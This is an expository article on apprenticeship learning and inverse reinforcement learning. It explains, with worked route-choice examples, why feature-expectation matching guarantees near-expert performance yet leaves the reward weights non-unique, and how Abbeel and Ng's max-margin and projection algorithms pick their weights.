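# Why the reward weights found by feature-expectation matching are not unique

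## Linear rewards, feature expectations and learning from an expert

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert performing it. It belongs to reinforcement learning, where a program chooses actions step by step and a numerical reward scores each resulting situation. Normally an engineer writes the reward by hand, and an algorithm computes the behaviour that collects the most reward. Apprenticeship learning is for tasks where nobody can write the reward down but somebody can demonstrate what to do. The related field of inverse reinforcement learning infers from the demonstration a reward that would explain it.

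Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined linear rewards with learning from an expert, using highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays clear of kerbs and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. A reward for driving needs a number, or weight, for each of these concerns. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could specify the weights with any confidence. Their method takes the expert's driving as input and returns a way of driving that is about as good. It also produces a weight for each concern, but these weights need not match the expert's priorities, because the same way of driving can be the best choice under many different sets of weights.

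### Driving as a decision process without a reward

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task that unfolds in steps. It consists of a set of states (for a car, its lane and speed and the positions of nearby vehicles), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ and a reward function. The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1. We multiply a reward that arrives t steps after the start by γᵗ before adding it to the total, so later rewards count for less. Abbeel and Ng remove the reward function and keep the rest. A policy, written π, gives the probability of taking each action in every state.

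Abbeel and Ng assume that the missing reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as being in the right lane or having just hit another car, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With k features, every state s has a list φ(s) of k numbers. A weight vector w holds one number per feature, and the reward of state s is w·φ(s). The expert acts on the true weights w*, which the learner does not know. Abbeel and Ng also require the absolute values of the true weights to add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

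The ratio of two weights gives the trade-off between their features. If speed has weight 0.6 and comfort 0.4, one unit of speed adds as much reward as 1.5 units of comfort.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features is restrictive, because someone has to choose the features beforehand and include everything the expert cares about. For example, if a driver likes speed up to the limit and dislikes it beyond that, the reward needs two features, because a single weight on speed cannot change sign. The assumption is still common in the field, according to *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025), which treats a variant in which the weights may differ from one time step to the next.

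### Value as a weighted sum of feature totals

The value of a policy is the discounted total reward that it collects on average, over the random starting state and every random event afterwards. With s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states along the way,

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ].

Each reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s) with the same w, so w comes out of the sum. Expectations are linear, so w comes out of the expectation as well:

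V(π) = w·E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ] = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations of the policy π, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature when someone follows π. It depends on the road, the traffic and the policy, but not on the weights.

Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same value under every w. Conversely, if μ(π₁) and μ(π₂) differ, the weight vector w = μ(π₁) − μ(π₂) gives π₁ the higher value, because the difference in value is the squared distance between μ(π₁) and μ(π₂).

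Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the only feature is being in the right lane of a two-lane road. A car that always stays in the right lane collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. One driver tosses a fair coin at every step to choose the lane, and has an expected total of 5. Another tosses a coin once at the start and stays in the chosen lane, and also has an expected total of 5. The two drivers behave differently, but any weight on the right-lane feature gives them the same expected reward. Adding a feature for lane changes would make it possible to distinguish them. Their totals are also equal only on average, since the driver who tosses once gets either 10 or 0, while the other driver's totals vary around 5. The methods in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* have the stricter goal of matching the whole distribution of the expert's returns.

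The symbol μE stands for the expert's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng estimate μE by averaging the discounted feature totals of recorded trips. Matching means finding a policy whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of μE. Such a policy has a value close to the expert's whatever the true weights are, provided their size is bounded.

### Mixed policies and the attainable set

A learner can also combine policies. Take two of them, π₁ and π₂, and a coin that lands heads with probability λ. Toss it once at the start of the trip, follow π₁ to the end on heads and π₂ to the end on tails. This is a mixed policy, and the same construction works with any number of policies and a suitable lottery among them. A share λ of all trips has expected feature totals μ(π₁) and the remaining share has μ(π₂), so the feature expectations of the mixture are

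λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂).

Mixing policies averages their feature expectations. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line from μ(π₂) to μ(π₁).

The attainable set is the convex hull of the feature expectations of all policies in the environment, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. With two features, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the outermost points. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, call it the feature expectations polytope. They build it from deterministic policies alone, which take one fixed action in each state, because policies that randomise at every step add no further points. The number of deterministic policies is finite, but three actions and a hundred states already give 3 to the power of 100, a number with 48 digits, so nobody computes the set by listing its corners. The set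 is still manageable because a mixture of at most k + 1 policies can reach any point in it, and because some corner has the highest value for any w. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that solves for the best policy under w can find that corner without computing the others.

### Four routes

In a problem small enough to draw, a driver chooses once among four routes, each with a score for speed and a score for comfort. Because there is only one step and no randomness, the feature expectations of a policy that takes route C are that route's two scores. The last three columns give the value of each route under three weight vectors, with the weight on speed first.

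| Route | Speed | Comfort | w = (0.5, 0.5) | w = (0.6, 0.4) | w = (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With speed on the horizontal axis and comfort on the vertical axis, A is at the origin, B is one unit to its right and D is one unit above it. C is above and to the right of the line from B to D, since its two scores add up to 1.4 and those of every point on the line add up to 1. The attainable set is the four-sided region with corners A, B, C and D. Choosing between B and D by a fair coin toss gives the point (0.5, 0.5), which no single route matches. With equal weights of 0.5 each, that mixture is worth 0.5 and C is worth 0.7.

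The expert takes C, so μE = (0.8, 0.6).

### Two goals and one minimax problem

Apprenticeship learning and inverse reinforcement learning both start from μE but have different goals. Let W be the set of weight vectors that the learner considers possible.

Apprenticeship learning seeks a policy π that does at least as well as the expert for every w in W:

w·μ(π) ≥ w·μE for all w.

Inverse reinforcement learning seeks a weight vector w under which the expert does at least as well as every policy:

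w·μE ≥ w·μ(π) for all π.

In practice both inequalities need to hold only up to a small tolerance. The first goal allows for a suboptimal expert, as Abbeel and Ng do. The second goal is to find a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, assuming that one exists.

A good reason to learn the expert's reward, rather than only copy its actions, is that the reward can apply in new situations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. If the robot only copies the expert's turns, it has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited. If it has learned a preference for roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, it can plan a new route. Using a reward in new situations this way depends on having found the right one.

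Zahavy and colleagues write the two goals as two sides of a single problem. Consider the gap w·μ(π) − w·μE, the learner's advantage over the expert under w. Apprenticeship learning chooses the policy that makes the gap as large as possible when the weights are the worst possible for that policy:

max over π of min over w of [ w·μ(π) − w·μE ].

Inverse reinforcement learning chooses the weights that make the gap as small as possible when the policy is the best possible for those weights:

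min over w of max over π of [ w·μ(π) − w·μE ].

Here π ranges over mixed policies as well, and W is convex, so the two expressions have the same value by von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, had earlier based an algorithm on the same idea of a game between a policy and a set of weights.

The two sides have the same value but different numbers of solutions. Let W be the unit ball, the set of all weight vectors of length at most 1, which Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches. The common value is then 0. A learner who copies the expert has a gap of 0 under every w, and no learner can guarantee more than 0, because w = (0, 0) is in the ball and makes every gap 0.

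A policy guarantees 0 only if its feature expectations equal μE exactly. Any other policy does worse than the expert under the weight vector that points from μ(π) towards μE. Of the four routes, only C does at least as well as the expert under every w. Route D, for example, does worse under weights proportional to (0.8, −0.4), which reward speed and penalise comfort.

On the weight side, every w that leaves no policy better than the expert's reaches 0. The table contains two such vectors, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), since C has the highest value under both. The vector (0.9, 0.1) does not qualify, because B's value under it is 0.12 higher than C's. The consistent set contains all the weight vectors under which the expert's behaviour is optimal in the observed environment. Zahavy and colleagues show that the same asymmetry affects computing time. The squared distance to μE has a single lowest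 point in the attainable set, and their fast convergence result for apprenticeship learning relies on the curvature that makes this point unique. The inverse problem lacks that curvature because its solution is not unique.

The choice of W can change the common value. Syed and Schapire's version uses weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose the expert takes A, the route with no speed and no comfort. A learner who takes C five times in six and D otherwise has feature expectations of (2/3, 2/3), which beats the expert by 2/3 under every permitted w. No policy can guarantee more, because under the weights (1/3, 2/3) the best routes are worth exactly 2/3. Knowing in advance that both features are desirable lets the learner improve on a poor expert. If W is the unit ball, the learner can't guarantee any improvement on this expert, because A is the best route for somebody who hates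 speed and comfort.

### Degeneracy

The lack of a unique answer was known before Abbeel and Ng's work. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They called the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that the set of such functions is large. The simplest of them is zero everywhere. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, w = 0 satisfies the inequality of inverse reinforcement learning for every policy and gives no policy a higher value than another. It would therefore fit an expert who takes A, B or D just as well as one who takes C.

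Excluding the zero vector does not make the weights unique. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) both make C the best route. A driver with the first set values speed and comfort equally, and a driver with the second gives speed 1.5 times the weight of comfort. Both make the same choice every time, so watching more trips would not tell them apart. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with observing in 1998 that the reward remains unidentifiable even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) discusses whether expert data can identify the reward before it presents any method of estimating one.

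Ng and Russell added heuristics for choosing among the rewards that fit. These favour a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, which makes the problem definite and lets a computer solve it efficiently by linear programming. Treating the result as the expert's true reward assumes that the true reward also separates the policies sharply, and the demonstrations cannot show whether it does.

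## Why matching feature expectations is enough, whatever the weights

Abbeel and Ng showed that if a learner's feature expectations are close to the expert's, the learner gets nearly as much reward as the expert under every weight vector of bounded size. The learner therefore doesn't need to pick the right reward out of the many that fit. Their four-line proof uses no fact about the expert's weights except their size.

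### The bound

Write ‖x‖₂ for the ordinary length of a vector x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries (its 2-norm), and ‖x‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of its entries (its 1-norm). Suppose the learner has found a policy π̃ with ‖μ(π̃) − μE‖₂ ≤ ε, and take any w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. The value of a policy is w times its feature expectations, so the gap in value between learner and expert is

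|w·μ(π̃) − w·μE|.

Both terms contain the same w, which comes out as a common factor:

|w·(μ(π̃) − μE)|.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this product. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine lies between −1 and 1. The gap is therefore at most

‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μE‖₂.

The first factor is at most 1, because the length of a vector never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The second is at most ε by assumption. The gap is therefore at most ε.

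In the four-route example, a learner who takes C nine times in ten and B otherwise has feature expectations (0.82, 0.54), about 0.063 from the expert's (0.8, 0.6). With weights (0.5, 0.5), the learner earns 0.68 and the expert 0.70. With weights (0.9, 0.1), the learner earns slightly more than the expert, 0.792 compared with 0.78. For any weight vector of length 1 or less, their rewards differ by at most about 0.063.

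The limit on the size of w only fixes the unit of reward. Doubling every weight doubles the value of every policy, and so the gap between any two policies, but doesn't change their ranking. The proof also doesn't require the expert to perform well, because it never compares the expert with other policies.

### Two norms

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true weights satisfy ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1, but their algorithm searches all vectors with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. The 2-norm condition allows larger rewards. For example, the vector (0.707, 0.707) has length 1 but gives a reward of 1.41 in a state where both features equal 1, and with k features the reward can reach √k. In their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues assume ‖w*‖₂ ≤ 1 to bound rewards by 1, but this works only for a single feature. Their version of the guarantee still holds, because Cauchy-Schwarz requires only the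 2-norm bound.

The search uses the 2-norm because the distance to the expert's feature expectations is a 2-norm distance. With two features, the vectors allowed for w* fill a diamond with corners at 1 and −1 on each axis. The vectors in the search fill the disc around that diamond, so a guarantee for every vector in the disc also holds for w*.

The larger set makes the condition stricter than necessary. If w* lies in the diamond, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature where learner and expert differ most. For the learner who sometimes takes B, that feature is comfort, and the worst gap is 0.06, a little below the distance of 0.063. The difference grows with the number of features. If sixteen features are each off by 0.025, the distance is 0.1, but no weight vector with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 produces a gap above 0.025. If the weights must also be non-negative and add up to 1, the worst gap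 is the learner's largest shortfall on any single feature. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) presents this result in terms of costs.

### The converse

The bound runs from matching to good performance. The implication also holds in reverse. Suppose a policy π falls short of the expert by at most ε under every w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. Let d = μE − μ(π), and suppose d is not zero. The vector w = d/‖d‖₂ has length 1, and under it the shortfall is

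w·μE − w·μ(π) = (d·d)/‖d‖₂ = ‖d‖₂.

By Cauchy-Schwarz no other vector in the ball does worse for the learner, so

max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of [ w·μE − w·μ(π) ] = ‖μE − μ(π)‖₂.

A policy performs within ε of the expert for every weight vector in the ball exactly when its feature expectations are within ε of the expert's. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, derive the same identity between largest shortfall and distance, using costs instead of rewards, and conclude that feature matching amounts to minimising the worst-case loss.

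*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes matching feature expectations as both necessary and sufficient for equalling the expert's performance when the reward is linear in the features. Matching is necessary only because the learner does not know the weights. A learner who knew the weights were (0.9, 0.1) could take B and get a reward of 0.90, compared with the expert's 0.78, even though its feature expectations would be 0.63 away from the expert's.

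### A successful match is no evidence for particular weights

Whether a learner has matched the expert depends only on μ(π) and μE, not on the weights. A learner who matches the driver on route C performs as well as that driver whether the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.4) or (0.9, 0.1). The learner's good performance is therefore equally probable under each of these vectors, so observing it doesn't change the odds between them.

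We can rule out (0.9, 0.1) from the driver's choice of C only by comparing C with the other routes and assuming that the driver always takes the best route by their own weights. The guarantee requires neither the comparison nor the assumption.

Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations and "not on recovering the true underlying reward function". In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) say that if a matching policy is optimal under some weight vector, it is reasonable to call that vector an estimate of the expert's weights. But they add that, in general, many weight vectors lead to policies with the same expected feature totals.

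The performance guarantee applies only to the policy, and textbook presentations can blur this. Gammelli and colleagues introduce apprenticeship learning as a method that addresses reward ambiguity by finding a policy that matches the expert. They correctly explain that such a policy performs comparably even when the recovered reward differs from the true one. Matching makes the ambiguity harmless for performing as well as the expert in the same environment, but it doesn't reduce the number of weight vectors that fit. Their pseudocode still returns a weight vector along with the policy, under the name "learned parameters" and with the symbol ŵ*, which normally marks an estimate of w*.

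### Limits of the guarantee

The bound also prevents the learner from doing much better than the expert. Syed and Schapire point out that the learner will do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". Suppose the expert takes route A although the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The expert earns 0, and a learner whose feature expectations are within 0.1 of the expert's earns at most 0.07, while route C is worth 0.7.

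If a learner is guaranteed never to fall short of the expert by more than ε under any weights in the ball, it can never beat the expert by more than ε either. This is because the ball contains −w whenever it contains w, and a learner that beats the expert by some amount under w falls short by the same amount under −w. A learner can aim to do better than the expert only by ruling out some weights beforehand. Syed and Schapire use non-negative weights and obtain a one-sided guarantee that the learner earns at least the expert's value, plus a bonus that is never negative, minus a tolerance.

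The guarantee also assumes that learner and expert face the same transition probabilities, starting states and discount factor, because the feature expectations depend on all three. Suppose two cars start in the left lane. The first moves right for the first step after the start, then returns to the left lane and stays there. The second stays left for that step, then moves right and stays there. With γ = 0.5, both have a discounted right-lane total of 0.5, so they match. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 0.9 and 8.1. A change to the road can also make two matching policies stop matching, as a later section discusses.

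Finally, the true reward may depend on something outside the features. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the guarantee as lost in that case. Abbeel and Ng describe it as weakening gradually, with the extra loss at most a constant times the largest error in representing any state's reward. The two descriptions are compatible because the constant can be large. An error of up to r in the reward at each step can produce an error of up to r/(1 − γ) in a policy's value, and twice that in the difference between two policies' values, which is 20r at γ = 0.9.

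The two coin-tossing drivers from the previous section show how such a loss arises. Both have a right-lane total of 5, so they match exactly on that feature. Suppose the true reward also deducts 0.1 for each lane change. The driver who tosses once at the start never changes lanes. The driver who tosses at every step changes lanes half the time and loses 0.45 in expectation. This is less than the worst case of 2, but the loss would be zero if the reward depended only on the matched feature. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) treats this as the usual situation, arguing that linear reward classes are often too restrictive to yield expert-like behaviour unless the features are designed very carefully.

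### How many demonstrations the guarantee needs

So far μE has been a known vector. In practice the learner estimates it from m recorded trips, and Abbeel and Ng calculate how many are enough. They allow half the tolerance ε for the estimate and half for the algorithm. For the estimate to lie within ε/2 of μE, it suffices that each of the k features is accurate to ε/(2√k). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random quantities strays from its mean, gives the probability that one feature misses this target. Adding up the k probabilities and requiring the sum to be at most δ gives

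m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ),

where log is the natural logarithm. With this many trips, the learner comes within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ.

Take two features, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. Then ε(1 − γ) is 0.01, the first factor is 4/0.0001 = 40,000, and log 80 is about 4.38, so roughly 175,000 trips are enough. This tolerance is strict, because a feature total ranges from 0 to 10 and 0.1 is one per cent of that range. With ε = 1, the number of trips falls to about 1,750. Each trip also has to be long enough. According to Abbeel and Ng, cutting trips off after log(ε(1 − γ))/log γ steps adds an error of at most ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 44 steps.

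The formula gives a number of trips that is always enough, but often far fewer are needed. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution of feature totals in the permitted range, including one in which each trip collects either the maximum or nothing. If a driver takes route C every time, one trip is enough to determine μE.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid, with one feature for each of 64 square regions, a few of which carried reward. The learner could move in four directions, each move had a 30 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and γ was 0.99. For an accuracy of one per cent of the range and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about ten million trips. But in the experiment the learner needed only a few trips to come close to the expert's performance, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. The comparison somewhat overstates the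 learner's performance, because Abbeel and Ng scored the best of the policies that the algorithm returned, and identifying that policy requires the true reward or a human judge.

Later analyses reduce the dependence on the number of features, k. The factor k in the older formula comes from controlling the 2-norm of the error. When the absolute weights add up to at most 1, only the largest error on any single feature matters, and k then appears only inside the logarithm. Syed and Schapire prove a bound of this kind for their algorithm and believe that the argument carries over to Abbeel and Ng's. The tolerance in their formula can be at most a third of the accuracy wanted, which multiplies the number of trips by nine, so their bound improves on the older one only when k is above nine. Ziebart and colleagues also report a logarithmic dependence on k for the error in estimated feature expectations.

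### Matching without learning a reward

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm proposes a reward, solves for its best policy and repeats until the policies match the expert. The guarantee requires only this match, so a learner can also pursue it directly, as Ho and colleagues do by adjusting a policy's parameters in small steps. At each step, they compute the cost function under which the current policy does worst relative to the expert, then change the policy to do better under that function. They guarantee convergence only to a local minimum, so the final distance to μE has to be checked before the performance bound can be applied.

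Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, build a similar method on successor features, which are the expected discounted feature totals starting from a given state and action. A neural network learns to predict these totals, and averaging its predictions over starting states and the policy's actions gives the learner's feature expectations. The recorded trips give the expert's. The method uses the difference, μE − μ(π), as the weight vector for the next small change to the policy. It trains no separate reward model and never solves a full reinforcement learning problem for a fixed reward.

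Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated movement tasks with walker, cheetah and quadruped bodies. For each task, the learner saw the states from one expert demonstration but not the expert's actions. Averaged over the tasks, its normalised return was 16 per cent above that of the competing methods, two of which had access to the actions. The team implemented some of the competing methods itself. The network learns the features during training, so the performance guarantee requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of learned features. Jain and colleagues expect this to hold and offer the experimental results as support, but they do not prove it.

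The weight vector that most sharply separates learner from expert, called a "witness", describes the learner's current error. In the four-route example, a learner who takes B one time in ten is too fast and too uncomfortable, so the witness is proportional to (−0.02, 0.06), which penalises speed and rewards comfort. For a learner who takes D one time in ten, it is proportional to (0.08, −0.04), with both signs reversed. The expert takes C in both cases, but C is not the best route under either vector. D is best under the first and B under the second. When the learner matches the expert exactly, the difference between their feature expectations is (0, 0), so there is no direction to interpret as a preference.

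## Where the weights of the max-margin and projection algorithms come from

Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for matching an expert. Both compare the expert with the policies found so far, choose a witness (a weight vector that separates the two), and compute the best policy under the reward it defines. They repeat these steps while the expert can still be separated from the policies. The final weight vector therefore depends on the earlier policies that failed to match the expert.

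### The max-margin algorithm

The first algorithm needs μE, a tolerance ε and the environment without its reward.

1. Pick any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations μ₀.
2. Among all weight vectors of length at most 1, find the w that makes the smallest of the numbers w·(μE − μⱼ) as large as possible, where j runs over the policies found so far. Call the result t, the margin.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
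4. Use a reinforcement learning algorithm to find the best policy under the reward w·φ(s).
5. Compute the feature expectations of that policy, add them to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 searches for a reward under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the largest possible margin. Abbeel and Ng call this an inverse reinforcement learning step, in which the algorithm tries to infer the expert's reward.

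A support vector machine solves the same problem. It is a classifier that separates two groups of points by the line (or hyperplane, in more dimensions) with the widest gap on either side. Here μE is the only point in one group, and the policies on the list form the other. The vector w has length 1, is perpendicular to the separating line and points toward the expert's side.

There is a second way to find w, through the comparison point. Take all weighted averages of the μⱼ found so far, and let μ̄ be the one nearest to μE. Write d = μE − μ̄ and suppose that d is not zero. For every policy on the list, d·(μⱼ − μ̄) is at most 0, because otherwise a small step from μ̄ towards μⱼ would bring the average closer to the expert. Hence

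d·(μE − μⱼ) = d·d − d·(μⱼ − μ̄) ≥ ‖d‖₂².

Dividing by ‖d‖₂ shows that the unit vector d/‖d‖₂ gives the expert an advantage of at least ‖d‖₂ over every policy on the list. No other permitted vector does as well. Since μ̄ is an average of the μⱼ, the smallest advantage under any w is at most w·d, and d/‖d‖₂ is the only permitted w for which w·d reaches ‖d‖₂. So while the margin is positive, t is the distance from the comparison point to the expert, and w points from the comparison point toward the expert.

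### The projection algorithm

Step 2 requires a quadratic programming solver. Abbeel and Ng's second algorithm avoids this by keeping a single comparison point instead of the whole list. It starts with μ̄ = μ₀. In each round it sets

w = μE − μ̄

and takes t to be the length of w. If t is above ε, it finds the best policy under w, with feature expectations μ, and moves the comparison point along the line from μ̄ to μ until it is as near to μE as the line allows:

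new μ̄ = μ̄ + α(μ − μ̄), where α = (μ − μ̄)·(μE − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖₂².

If both algorithms start from the same policy and μE is known exactly, they produce the same first two weight vectors, apart from length. With one policy on the list, the comparison point is that policy, and with two, it lies on the segment between them. The algorithms can differ from the third vector on, because max-margin searches all weighted averages of the policies on the list, while projection searches only the line from its old comparison point to the newest policy.

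As with any witness, the entries of w record where the learner still differs from the expert.

### Three runs with the same expert

In the four-route problem, the expert takes C, so μE = (0.8, 0.6). The table shows the steps of the projection algorithm starting from each of the other routes. Max-margin finds the same routes in the same order, with each w rescaled to length 1. The last column is the final weight on comfort divided by the final weight on speed.

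| Start | First w | Route found | Second w | Route found | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | C | none | none | 0.75 |
| B | (−0.2, 0.6) | D | (0.2, 0.2) | C | 1 |
| D | (0.8, −0.4) | B | (0.2, 0.2) | C | 1 |

The learner starts from A, which has no speed and no comfort, so the first w equals the expert's feature expectations. Under this w, C is worth 1.0, B 0.8 and D 0.6, so the learner finds C immediately.

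The learner starts from B, which is 0.2 above C on speed and 0.6 below it on comfort. The first w is therefore (−0.2, 0.6), which penalises speed. Under this w, D is worth 0.6 and C only 0.2, so the learner overshoots C and moves to D. The nearest point to C on the line between B and D is (0.6, 0.4), which is 0.2 below C on each feature. The next w is therefore (0.2, 0.2), under which C is worth 0.28 and B and D are worth 0.20 each.

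In the run from D, the first w is wrong in the opposite way, because it penalises comfort. It selects B, and the comparison point is then (0.6, 0.4) again.

All three runs match the same expert driver exactly. Read as preferences, the final weights from the first run imply that the driver values comfort three quarters as much as speed, while those from the other two imply that the driver values them equally. The runs differ only in their first policy, which Abbeel and Ng say to pick at random.

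The first policy can mix routes. A learner who starts by taking B four times in ten and A otherwise has feature expectations of (0.4, 0). The first w is (0.4, 0.6), so the learner finds C with a ratio of 1.5. If the learner starts by taking D three times in ten and A otherwise, the first w is (0.8, 0.3), and the learner finds C with a ratio of 0.375. In this problem, a learner with a suitable first policy can get any ratio that makes C strictly the best route, and the next section works out the range of these ratios. The learner gets a particular ratio by starting a short distance from C, in the direction opposite to the desired weights. A learner who starts at C itself gets w = (0, 0) and stops without any weights.

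### How many rounds the algorithms need

Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 limits the number of rounds for both algorithms. They stop with a margin of at most ε after a number of rounds of order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ).

The reason is geometric. Let d now stand for the distance from the comparison point to the expert. The new policy is the best one under w, so it lies at least as far along w as the expert does. A line from the comparison point to the new policy therefore passes near the expert, unless the new policy is far off to the side. It can't be very far off, since every feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which puts any two policies within D = √k/(1 − γ) of each other. In the worst case the new policy is at distance D from the expert, at a right angle to w. The three points then form a right-angled triangle, and the new distance d′ is its height above the longest side:

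1/d′² = 1/d² + 1/D².

Each round thus adds at least 1/D² to 1/d². After n rounds the distance d is at most D/√n, so k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds are enough to reduce it to ε. Theorem 1 has an extra logarithmic factor because Abbeel and Ng's proof assumes that every round makes only the smallest improvement any round can make. (Their lemma as printed uses k/(1 − γ) for D, which would put k² in the theorem, but the proof of the theorem uses the tighter √k/(1 − γ).) The max-margin algorithm satisfies the same bound because its comparison point is the nearest point in a larger set.

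With two features and γ = 0.9, the shorter formula gives 200 rounds for ε = 1 and 20,000 for ε = 0.1. Like the formula for the number of demonstrations, it is a worst-case bound, but the runs above took one or two rounds.

### Projection as a descent method

Zahavy and colleagues obtained the bound without the logarithm by recognising that the projection algorithm is the method Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. At each step, the method computes the negative gradient, the direction in which the function falls fastest. It then finds the point of the set furthest in that direction and moves part of the way towards it.

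Zahavy and colleagues apply this to half the squared distance to the expert,

h(x) = ½‖x − μE‖₂²,

with x ranging over the attainable set. The gradient of h at the comparison point is μ̄ − μE, so the negative gradient is μE − μ̄, the projection algorithm's w. The point of the attainable set furthest in that direction belongs to the best policy under w. The step that reduces h most is the α given above. Somewhat ironically, as they remark, the "projection" algorithm belongs to a family known as projection-free, because it never has to project a point onto the attainable set directly.

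The weights are therefore the gradient of an error function. Their length is the remaining error, so they shrink to zero as the learner approaches the expert. The gradient at the minimum is zero wherever the descent began, but the last gradient before the minimum depends on the direction from which the descent arrived. The shrinking is harder to notice in max-margin, which rescales w to length 1 in every round, so a learner that is almost right has weights as large as one that is completely wrong.

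The equivalence holds after a slight modification that keeps α between 0 and 1. α stays in that range without the modification when μE is exact and attainable, but it may not when the learner estimates μE. Suppose faulty sensors record the driver on route C as (0.84, 0.63), five per cent too high on both features. Starting from A, the algorithm finds C and computes α = 1.05. The original version moves past C to (0.84, 0.63) and stops with a margin of 0, although no policy reaches that point. The modified version stops at C, with w = (0.04, 0.03). The best route under this w is again C, so further iterations change neither the comparison point nor w.

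The remaining vector equals the sensor error. If the sensors had recorded (0.83, 0.64), the vector would have been (0.03, 0.04), and the ratio of comfort to speed would have been 1.33 instead of 0.75. Estimating μE from too few trips can have the same effect. Abbeel and Ng allow for this in the longer version of their proof, where the algorithm converges to a small ball around the estimate.

The max-margin algorithm also belongs to the Frank-Wolfe family. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, identify it with the "fully corrective" variant, which finds the best average of all earlier points in each round instead of moving along one line. The difference shows up with an expert who takes C nine times in ten and B otherwise, so that μE = (0.82, 0.54). Starting from A, the projection algorithm goes through these rounds:

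| Round | w | Comfort ÷ speed | Distance to expert | Route found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.820, 0.540) | 0.66 | 0.982 | C |
| 2 | (0.036, −0.048) | −1.33 | 0.060 | B |
| 3 | (0.0162, 0.0059) | 0.37 | 0.0172 | C |
| 4 | (0.0165, 0.0010) | 0.06 | 0.0165 | B |

Max-margin finishes after the second round because a suitable average of B and C equals μE. Projection can only dilute its earlier choices, so it alternates between B and C while A's share of its comparison point slowly fades. In round 4 that share is still about 1.7 per cent. The weights alternate too, and their ratio turns negative in round 2. If this expert is acting optimally, B and C must be worth the same to them, which requires comfort to have a third of the weight of speed, but none of the four vectors has that ratio.

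Zahavy and colleagues speed up the projection algorithm by adding "away steps", which directly reduce the probability of an earlier policy. This would help with A here. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), with a constant that depends on the shape of the attainable set. The version with away steps clearly outperformed the one without them in tests on a five-by-five grid and a driving simulator, averaged over ten runs each.

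It is less clear whether max-margin converges faster than projection. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* derives a better theoretical rate for max-margin and adds that Abbeel and Ng saw this advantage in their experiments. But Abbeel and Ng reported that, averaged over 40 runs on a 128 by 128 grid, the two algorithms converged at similar rates, with projection slightly ahead.

### When the margin reaches zero

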